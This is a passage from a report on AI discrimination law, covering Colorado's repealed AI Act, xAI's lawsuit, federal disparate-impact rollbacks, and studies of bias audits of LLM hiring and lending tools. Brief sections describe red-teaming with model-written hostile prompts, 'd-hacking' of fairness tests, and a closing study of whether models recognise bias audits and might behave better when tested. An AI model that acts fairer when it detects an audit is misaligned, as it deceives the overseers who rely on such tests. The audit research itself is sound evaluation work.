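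The Act gave a company that carried out its specific duties a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, and it set no pass mark. Suppose a lender's model approved 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the lender had done its assessments and given the required notices, the attorney general couldn't win on that ratio alone and would have needed evidence of carelessness, for example that the lender had recorded the gap and never looked into it. The presumption applied only to the attorney general's cases under the Act, so a rejected borrower could still sue under discrimination law.

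The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. Whether an impact is unlawful depends partly on whether the deployer can justify it. A company that sells a CV scorer to 500 employers can't easily know in advance which of them will have a ratio of 0.75, or which will be able to justify it.

Defenders can reply that employers have been subject to an equally open standard under Title VII for more than 50 years. But courts apply Title VII to a particular employer's practice after a dispute arises, whereas Colorado expected developers to foresee problems among all their customers. The complaint about vagueness is therefore reasonable for developers but much weaker for deployers, which can look at their own results.

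The Act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk-management programme and impact assessments if they met certain conditions, including that they hadn't trained the system on their own data. It had no matching exemption for small developers.

### xAI's lawsuit and the repeal

The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, then used a special session that August to move the date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the Act.

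xAI claimed that the Act violated its right to free speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied people the equal protection of the laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In its complaint, quoted by the legal news service Mealey's in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI said the Act would force it to abandon "its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. The company also quoted leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, who had expressed doubts about the Act.

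On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department made only the equal-protection claim. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or redress historic discrimination. The exemption was narrower than that suggests, since it applied to systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes.

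Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". This could happen if a lender's model predicted defaults accurately and the lender distorted its scores to close a gap between groups. But if the gap comes from a factor that doesn't help predict defaults, the lender could drop that factor without making the scores less accurate.

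Weiser agreed temporarily not to enforce the Act. Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that the judge approved this agreement and the department's intervention within hours. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, instead describes a temporary restraining order of 27 April. Either way, enforcement was on hold before the court had decided whether the Act was constitutional.

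Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. EPIC thought the new law might leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over, because it removed many of the provisions the company had challenged.

### Notice and appeal in place of testing

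The new law drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and the duties to look for it, and keeps those that inform individuals.

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company is using the system | Yes | Yes |
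| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Yes, including impact assessments | Yes, of compliance with the new duties |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any automated output that affects an important decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. An employer that gives a language model's score 40% of the weight would have to comply, although it could fall outside New York's law. But Colorado's law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, so a model that writes a paragraph about each CV could fall outside both laws.

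A rejected applicant must receive a plain-language explanation of the decision and the system's role in it. They can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can correct factual errors but not "opinions, predictions, scores". If they get a human review, the reviewer must consider the underlying evidence, have the power to change the decision, and not simply defer to the system.

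Unlike a bias audit, these rights let applicants have errors in their own cases corrected. If the system misreads a date and wrongly records a ten-year career break, the applicant can have that fixed even if the system has an impact ratio of 1.00.

For at least three years, companies must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the law. The law's examples include version numbers and change logs. The law doesn't require a company to record applicants' race or sex, or to compare results between groups.

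Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's regulator struggled to enforce its audit law without new resources, and Colorado's regulator has a much wider range of decisions to oversee.

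The law also exempts many users of AI. It treats insurers covered by the state's 2021 insurance law as compliant in their insurance business, even though the testing rules under that law are unfinished. Most of the new duties don't apply to health-care providers and health plans except when they hire, and lenders can often rely on notices that federal law already requires.

Developers and deployers can both still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, and complying with SB 26-189, including its notice requirements, is no defence. The act also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. But Colorado's AI law no longer imposes a general duty on companies to check their AI systems for discrimination beforehand.

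### What the federal changes bind

The federal government began to act against disparate impact more than a year before the June 2026 opinion. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). A second order, in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers the intervention in Colorado consistent with that order.

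| Federal action | Whom it binds | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 order on disparate impact | Federal agencies | Statutes, private claims and state laws |
| December 2025 order on state AI laws | Federal agencies | State laws, unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| June 2026 opinion on Title VII | The EEOC and possibly other agencies | Court rulings, private claims and state laws |
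| 2026 credit rule | Federal regulators, unless a court sets it aside | State lending laws |
| January 2026 housing proposal | Nobody until it is final | Claims under the Fair Housing Act |

Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the June opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC. Both point out that it is not a court ruling. Private claims therefore remain available unless judges decide otherwise, as another firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, advises employers. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, so it gives Workday little help against the age claim in *Mobley*.

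The EEOC has been withdrawing its rules and guidance. It rescinded its affirmative-action guidelines on 6 July 2026, according to Ogletree. In October it voted to drop its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*), and on 8 December it voted to stop requiring companies to report their workforce demographics (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*).

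Companies with at least 100 employees had filed these reports since 1966, giving the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories. The EEOC argued that the requirement might promote discrimination instead of reducing it (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports don't cover rejected applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate selection rates. They could still show that a company employed unusually few people from one group and might need a closer look.

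The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main rule against credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Plaintiffs have asked a federal court to vacate the new rule, and the case is pending, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Lenders in California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still face strict state rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, so a bank that lends nationally may have to keep testing for unequal outcomes.

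The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave questions of disparate-impact liability to the courts. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Backs HUD’s Rescinding Disparate Impact Liability Rule* (2026) supported the proposal and objected to punishing people who "did not intend to discriminate". The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so HUD can't abolish them. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, removing the rules could make these claims harder to enforce.

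The Supreme Court could limit disparate-impact liability in ways that the orders and the opinion can't. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that Act to forbid certain discriminatory results, but the Court held that it imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Title VII may therefore be open to a similar reading, even though Congress wrote disparate impact into it. A ruling that the Constitution limits disparate-impact laws would also bind the states.

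### Proving intent and finding patterns

Civil rights advocates reply that a law against intentional discrimination would miss much of the harm that AI systems can do. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows thinks the legal question should be whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

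An employer that leases a CV scorer may not know that it marks down career breaks, and there may be no email or meeting in which anyone decided to exclude women. A name-swap test won't find the problem. If the law forbade only intentional discrimination, a rejected woman would probably have no claim, even if career breaks were unrelated to job performance.

The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow claims against practices with "no plausible job-relatedness", which is a partial answer. But an employer can almost always suggest a plausible reason for preferring applicants without career breaks. To show that the reason is wrong, the applicant would need data on how well people with and without breaks performed.

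Another weakness of notice is that it doesn't show applicants whether a lender rejects one group more often than another. Suppose the lender that rejected 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of 1,000 white applicants tells all 600 that their credit histories were too short. Every notice could be accurate, and a human reviewer who looked at one file could reasonably confirm the decision. Nobody would see that the lender rejected Black applicants twice as often until someone counted the results by race.

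EPIC reports that 40 state attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. Their opposition shows broad support for states' power to regulate AI, but not necessarily for outcome testing, given Weiser's own doubts about the 2024 Act.

Notices could still help uncover a pattern indirectly. Rejected applicants in Colorado will be able to learn a system's name and version, so people rejected by the same system could find one another and bring a claim. A court could then order the company to hand over its results, if it had kept them. A legislature worried about balancing could require matched-pair tests before use and make companies preserve their outcome data for such disputes, without requiring them to meet a target.

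## Whether the tests measure unlawful discrimination

A legislature choosing among these four positions needs to know that a good test result often doesn't mean a system is free of discrimination. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio correctly and still miss a large gap in one job, and a developer can show that a model summarises everyone's CV equally well even though the summaries lead to unequal decisions. A bad result can also mislead, because the law excuses some disparities and some models' answers vary at random.

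### Pooled results and single jobs

The best evidence on real hiring decisions comes from the pymetrics data, which cover about 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The pooled ratios looked acceptable, but 82 positions (10.6% of those with enough data) showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction for multiple tests.

Bommasani and colleagues also found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions (5.3%). The correction is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of flagged positions, or about four of the 82.

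The flagged positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.7% and 18.5%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most recommended group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

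Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling can hide this. Its hypothetical tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
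|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.83 for white applicants |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.91 for Black applicants |

The pooled ratio is close to the 0.90 that pymetrics had for Black applicants, so someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to look into the finance job. The tool's results for the warehouse job don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

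Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of all applicants for the warehouse job and 40% of all applicants for the finance job, whatever their race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the warehouse and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose finance, the pooled rates are 72% for white applicants and 48% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

Grouping similar jobs together doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into broad occupations, only architecture and engineering still showed adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

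Combining demographic groups can hide gaps as well. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole. But when the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications had gone to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

These results don't prove unlawful discrimination in any of the 82 positions. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, and they couldn't tell whether a less harmful model would have served the employer equally well. Both questions arise in the later steps of a disparate-impact claim. US law also would not cover many of the applicants. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London.

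Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so many positions had too few applicants known to be Black or Asian to test. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. But people who withhold their race may do better or worse than those who state it, which could move the ratios in either direction.

The study's data end in 2022 and its models scored games, so it can't show how often language models that read CVs have adverse impact. Its lesson about pooling applies to any tool that screens for more than one job. The arithmetic would be the same if the EEOC rescinded the Uniform Guidelines, and National Law Review reports that rescission wouldn't affect how other agencies apply them.

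pymetrics had also adjusted its models to avoid adverse impact before employers used them, and an audit that it funded confirmed this for seven models. A model can pass on a developer's test data and still produce a gap among the people who actually apply.

Even a separate ratio for each job can't show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. However many positions people applied for, total rejection was more common than it would have been if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in the experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms, total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. Discrimination law doesn't help someone whom a shared vendor's models keep rejecting unless the reason is connected to a protected trait.

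### Why name swaps and selection rates disagree

Name swaps and selection rates can each miss what the other finds because they measure different kinds of fairness. Selection rates measure *group fairness*, which compares outcomes between groups. Name swaps measure *counterfactual fairness*, which *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a model's output staying the same when only the sensitive attribute changes.

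Some simple algebra shows how the two are related. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job. Let A be the share of men's CVs that pass under men's names, B the share of women's CVs that would pass if they carried men's names, and C the share of women's CVs that pass under women's names. The gap in selection rates is A − C, which is the same as

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B compares men's and women's CVs with men's names on both, so it reflects every difference between the CVs except the name. B − C changes only the names on the women's CVs. The gap between men's and women's selection rates is the sum of the two, while a name-swap test on the women's CVs measures only B − C.

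The tests can therefore disagree in both directions.

| | A | B | C | Effect of names (B − C) | Impact ratio (C ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model penalises career breaks and ignores names | 60% | 40% | 40% | None | 0.67 |
| The model penalises women's names, but the women have stronger CVs | 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.00 |

The pymetrics models, which were not given names, resemble the first row. The employer in that row must justify its adverse impact, and may be able to do so if unbroken experience predicts good work. In the second row the selection rates are identical, but there is disparate treatment, because about 100 fewer of 1,000 female applicants would get interviews than if they had used men's names.

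The two tests are more likely to agree if the auditor changes more than the name. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a standard classifier, not a language model, on a well-known set of US census records. The impact ratio by sex was 0.078, so the classifier gave women the favourable result less than a tenth as often as men. The audit also measured how much each person's score was moved by protected proxies, which are pieces of information that stand in for a protected trait. These proxies raised men's scores by an average of 7.5 points and lowered women's by 8.0, consistent with the gap in outcomes.

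An auditor of a CV scorer could likewise change the name, the women's college and the career break together. But the auditor would then have to decide which of these the employer may legitimately consider, as the writer of a certificate's specification must. Changing more of the CV makes the name-swap test agree more closely with the selection rates but makes a bad result harder to interpret.

### Good summaries and unequal decisions

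If a model summarises CVs and a recruiter makes the decisions, developers may test the quality of the summaries rather than the decisions. Zollo and colleagues showed in 2024 that this approach can fail badly. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs for social workers in New York, then made four versions of each, with a stereotypically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Five small language models summarised all 1,000 versions.

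The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference text's wording a summary reproduces. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the references. Each of the five models had nearly the same average score for all four groups, with differences of no more than 0.02. Llama 2 7B had the highest average, so a developer might have chosen it and claimed that no less discriminatory model was as good.

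Llama 3 70B, acting as the recruiter, then rated the applicants from 1 to 10 based on the summaries. Those who scored at least 9 got an interview. With Llama 2's summaries, the interview rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by 5.2 percentage points, although their CVs were identical apart from the names and email addresses. With Gemma 2 2B's summaries, the difference was less than 2 points.

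To find the source of the gap, Zollo and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise the CVs without names and added the names afterwards. The gap fell to 2 points (38.4% against 36.4%), which suggests most of the original gap came from the summaries rather than the recruiter's reaction to the names.

One pair of summaries by Qwen2 7B shows how weakly ROUGE scores relate to the interview decision. The summary of "Diego Hernandez"'s CV scored 0.42 and did not lead to an interview. The summary of the same CV under the name "John Harris" scored only 0.33, but it was longer, described him as compassionate and led to an interview.

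The experiment is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of how biased these models are. If interview rates were close to those in the follow-up, a gap of 5.2 percentage points with 250 CVs per group would give a z-score of only about 1.2 in an ordinary z-test. Comparing the same CVs under different names is more precise than that test assumes, but the experiment covered only one job and used a language model in place of the recruiter, and all the models are now old.

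Zollo and colleagues suggest testing summaries in ways that suit the job. Their alternative measures were the summary's length, how positive it sounded, and whether it used words associated with emotional intelligence or reliability. Gemma 2 had smaller gaps between groups than Llama 2 on all of them, so a developer who used these measures might have picked the fairer model.

A much larger experiment suggests that comparing average length and tone can also miss the problem. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs from four models, changing only the applicant's name within each comparison. Average length differed by less than one token between name groups, and average tone hardly differed. The differences were mostly in the last sentence of each summary, which explained how well the applicant suited the job, and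 they were large for only a small share of the CVs.

When one CV carried an Asian woman's name, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the applicant had "the ability to direct staff". When the same CV carried a Black man's name, it wrote that the applicant had experience of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". Scoring these phrases by their positive and negative words would show little difference, but a recruiter choosing a chief executive might see one.

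The researchers then had two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma, rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. For each CV they compared eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The table gives the share of name pairs in which only one version of the applicant scored at least 6. Gemma had written the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
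|---|---|---|
| The whole CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The last sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the whole CV, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the last sentence, more individual decisions changed with the name, but the average differences between groups nearly disappeared, so selection rates would look fair.

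The results are less worrying for the whole summary, which is what a recruiter would normally see. GPT-4o mini changed its decisions less often with the summaries than with the CVs. Much of the instability was also random. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the last sentence a lot, running the model again with the same name also changed it a lot.

A matched-pair test that only counts changed decisions can overstate a model's response to names, because some decisions change at random. Suppose a model ignores names, but its score for a borderline CV varies between 68 and 72 from one run to the next. With a cut-off of 70, changing the name would often seem to change the decision, but so would submitting the same CV twice. The auditor should therefore also run identical CVs twice. If 9% of decisions change with a new name and 7% change without one, only the difference of 2 percentage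 points suggests that the model is reacting to the name.

The auditor should also count the changes in each direction. If 80 applicants lose an interview when given a woman's name and 20 gain one, the model is treating women worse. If 50 lose an interview and 50 gain one, the auditor can't tell which group the model favours, although it may still be reacting to names.

Random changes could also make a fair model fail the statistical certificate in the earlier example, which required 368 name swaps without a changed decision. A model that ignored names but changed 1% of its decisions at random would pass only about one time in 40.

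Nghiem and colleagues consider such arbitrary decisions harmful even when no group does worse overall. An applicant who loses an interview because of random variation has good reason to complain, but discrimination law is mostly unsuited to that complaint.

Some tests measure only what a model associates with a name, without having it make a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname with an elite university. This link doesn't show that the model will prefer applicants with that surname.

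### Offensive output and other indirect measures

The other three case studies by Zollo and colleagues tested models for offensive or sexualised output. Two of them used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers often have another language model write the hostile prompts, and the choice of that model can change the result.

In the first of these experiments, seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions about women, and the researchers put all the questions to four chatbots. Across the seven sets, Llama 3 8B was the most likely to give toxic answers. But a developer who used only Mistral 7B's questions would have ranked Llama 3 8B the least biased of the four.

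The second experiment tested whether results from a single question hold in a longer conversation. The researchers put one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health before a hostile question about gay people. Gemma 2 2B seemed more biased than Gemma 2 9B when the hostile question came first, but the 9B model was consistently more biased when the question followed other exchanges. A hospital that tested models only on single questions could therefore choose the more biased one for conversations with patients.

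The last case study tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, which lets users adjust its guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely images stick to familiar patterns. The researchers asked for photos of white, Black, Asian and Latina women and used a classifier to rate how sexualised the images were. At a setting of 3, the groups were rated similarly. From 7 upwards, the images of Latina women were rated much more sexualised than the others. A developer could therefore truthfully report no large gap at 3 while users at higher settings were getting one.

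Zollo and colleagues use the term *d-hacking*, short for discrimination hacking, for testing that makes a system look fair when it isn't. A company can do this without meaning to, for example by trying several tests and keeping the one that seems to work best.

These three experiments show that the choice of test can change which model looks fairest, but they provide little evidence about unlawful discrimination in hiring or lending. Traditional discrimination law concerns who gets the job or the loan. Whether a chatbot insults women under pressure may not show whether it ranks their CVs fairly, so an employer that wants evidence about its CV scorer needs to test the scorer itself.

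### Equal mortgage decisions, unequal reasons

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a disparity in lending that neither approval rates nor matched-pair tests of decisions would have revealed. The study had four small open models approve or reject real mortgage applications from 2023. The models received each application twice, once with data from its real neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with data from a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. This produced 8,373 matched pairs in five states.

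Three of the models rejected applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often in most of the comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white neighbourhoods. The impact ratio, calculated from approval rates, was 0.69.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, treated the two versions almost equally. The larger of its two statistically significant gaps was in Illinois, where it approved 50.2% of applications for Black neighbourhoods and 52.5% for white neighbourhoods, a ratio of 0.96. An auditor who checked only decisions would probably have passed the model.

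But US lenders must also tell rejected applicants why, and Mistral's reasons differed by neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues looked at applications that Mistral rejected in both versions. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons and cited "Other" in 51.3% of these rejections. For the same applicants in white neighbourhoods, it gave an average of 2.6 reasons and cited "Other" in 7.7%.

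An applicant who is told their debts are too high can pay some off before applying again, but one who is given the reason "Other" doesn't know what to change. Federal credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons, so vague ones could themselves be a legal problem. Another model, which a developer had adapted for finance, cited applicants' credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

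Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. The researchers compared how often the models cited "Other" in 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and group. Under the ordinary prompt, the models cited it significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 comparisons. When the researchers added an instruction to make unbiased decisions and comply with credit law, the number rose to 35.

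The study probably exaggerates the gaps a careful lender would see. The prompt stated what percentage of the neighbourhood's residents belonged to minority groups, which a lender could leave out. It included no credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had rejected all of these applications, so the approval rates don't represent ordinary applicants. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format different from the one the models were trained on, and they tested no large commercial models. Still, the result for Mistral is a good reason to include explanations in any audit of a lending system.

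### What follows for the four positions

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that outsiders found what pymetrics' own pooled analysis had missed. But an auditor who pools results, as New York City allows, could miss it again. An audit law should therefore require a ratio for each job and set a rule for jobs with too little data to test. Of the 1,746 pymetrics positions, 974 had too little data on Black applicants. For such jobs, an employer could combine several years of results for the same job. If a tool writes summaries, the auditor needs data on the interviews that followed.

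A certificate for name swaps limits only B − C, which is a difficulty for supporters of formal guarantees. The certificate should also separate the effect of a new name from random variation. Otherwise, employers may reject a fair model whose output varies slightly at random and keep a stable one that penalises career breaks. A lender's certificate would have to cover the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

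Somebody has to find out why a ratio is low before a court can decide whether the employer is at fault, which gives some support for assessing the whole system. But the summary experiment suggests that such an assessment might accept the wrong model because its documentation looks thorough. A developer could document its tests of five models, record nearly equal ROUGE scores for every group and explain why it chose the best performer, even though that model was the wrong choice. An authority should ask for evidence that the developer's measure predicts who gets an interview.

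Opponents of outcome testing can accept all the pymetrics figures and still deny that they show anything unlawful. They disagree with the other three groups about whether A − B should matter legally when nobody intended it, and better measurement can't settle that. Their own standard requires more than name swaps. A lender that rejects people because of the racial make-up of their neighbourhood may be using it as a stand-in for race, and a test that changes only names would miss this. Opponents of outcome testing also have reason to oppose any law that lets an employer defend itself with a good impact ratio, since the ratio can be 1.00 while the model marks women down for their names.

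## Whether a result holds when the test format or the model changes

Suppose an auditor tests an employer's CV-scoring model in January, one CV at a time, and finds that men's and women's names get the same scores. In March the employer starts asking the model to rank ten CVs at once, and in June the provider replaces the model with a newer one. The January result may have been correct, but the audit tested neither the ranking task nor the new model.

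Published results on bias differ even between studies of the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with women's names when choosing from a group. When the same models proposed a salary for one candidate at a time, they offered women less on average than equally qualified men.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk suspected that the format of the question explained much of the disagreement. To test this, he wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills and education, modelled on GoFundMe fundraisers, and attached names associated with different races and sexes. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

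The models rated appeals with Black names 0.09 points higher on average than those with white names. When they ranked appeals, there was no clear difference between Black and white names, but they put Asian names 0.067 positions below white ones. That is a small effect, equivalent to dropping one place in one of every 15 lists.

The results for money depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals differed only in their names, most models nearly always gave everyone the same amount, and the average gap between white and other names was $36. In a disguised version, the appeals in each list also described different problems, and the gap rose to $121. Lukk balanced names and problems across the lists so he could still measure the effect of the names. An auditor who used only identical appeals would have found a gap less than a third as large.

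In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same pattern occurs in decisions that matter more to regulators. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these concerned job applications, credit files and emergency patients. They used 12 profiles in each field and gave every profile 40 names, so each group had exactly the same qualifications or symptoms. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles four at a time.

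The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's, in each field and format. None showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, for example, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, with a 95% range from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. If the gap were 0.5 points, about five of every 1,000 Black applicants would lose an interview because of it.

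### What the null result excludes

A study can find no significant difference either because there is no bias or because the study is too imprecise to detect it. To tell these cases apart, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis detected them. The sizes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the rankings vary.

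| Planted gap | Gap the analysis found | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger gaps. Its estimates for the smaller ones were close, but their ranges included zero, so the researchers would have reported a real gap of 0.10 as no significant difference. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is only about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale.

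For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected another 12,000 rankings of individual applications and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The test ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions, which is less than Lukk's figure. The finding is somewhat weaker than if they had planned the extra data collection, because they decided on it after seeing the first result. The smallest ranking gap they could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either.

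Despite the null result, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than white ones in hiring, about half the difference Lukk found. Four of the five models showed a difference in that direction, but the overall difference was too uncertain to be statistically significant after the correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran also let the models give applications equal ranks, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of earlier studies that forced a choice. When they gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, both differences were in the same direction as his, but neither was statistically significant. They suspect that something about the charity appeals produces the reversal, but they don't know what.

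The study tested only names, used very short prompts, and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. The result is good evidence that these five models don't react strongly to a name under those conditions. It doesn't cover other details, such as a women's college or a career break, and it can't replace a test of the employer's own prompt.

### List position

An application's place in the list also affected how the models ranked it. In the disguised rankings, the application at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The gap could be due to chance, so the study supports the claim that the position effect was as large as any demographic effect, but not that it was larger.

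List position can cause a disparity even if the model ignores names. Suppose an employer lists applicants referred by current staff first, and most of those applicants are men. The advantage of being listed first would go mostly to men, and a test that swapped names on single CVs would not detect this. The employer could avoid this by shuffling each list, or by ranking it several times in different orders and averaging the results.

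An auditor can also create a false disparity by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction, one new version seemed to lower the scores of Black names by 0.32 points relative to white ones. They then found that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those given white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording was only 0.01 points. A test plan should include this check, because without it an auditor could accuse an employer of discrimination that didn't exist.

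### Whether models recognise an audit

A model that recognises a bias test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. The table gives the share of requests that the models described as tests of fairness or bias.

| Type of request | Multiple-choice question | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
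| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised a list of identical applications as a test. The multiple-choice figures for the other lists are misleading, because the models chose "fairness test" just as often when the names all came from one group. Offering that option seems to have prompted the answer. When the models described requests in their own words, they never called one with a single application a fairness test. This favours the ordinary matched-pair test, which can send the two versions of a CV in separate requests.

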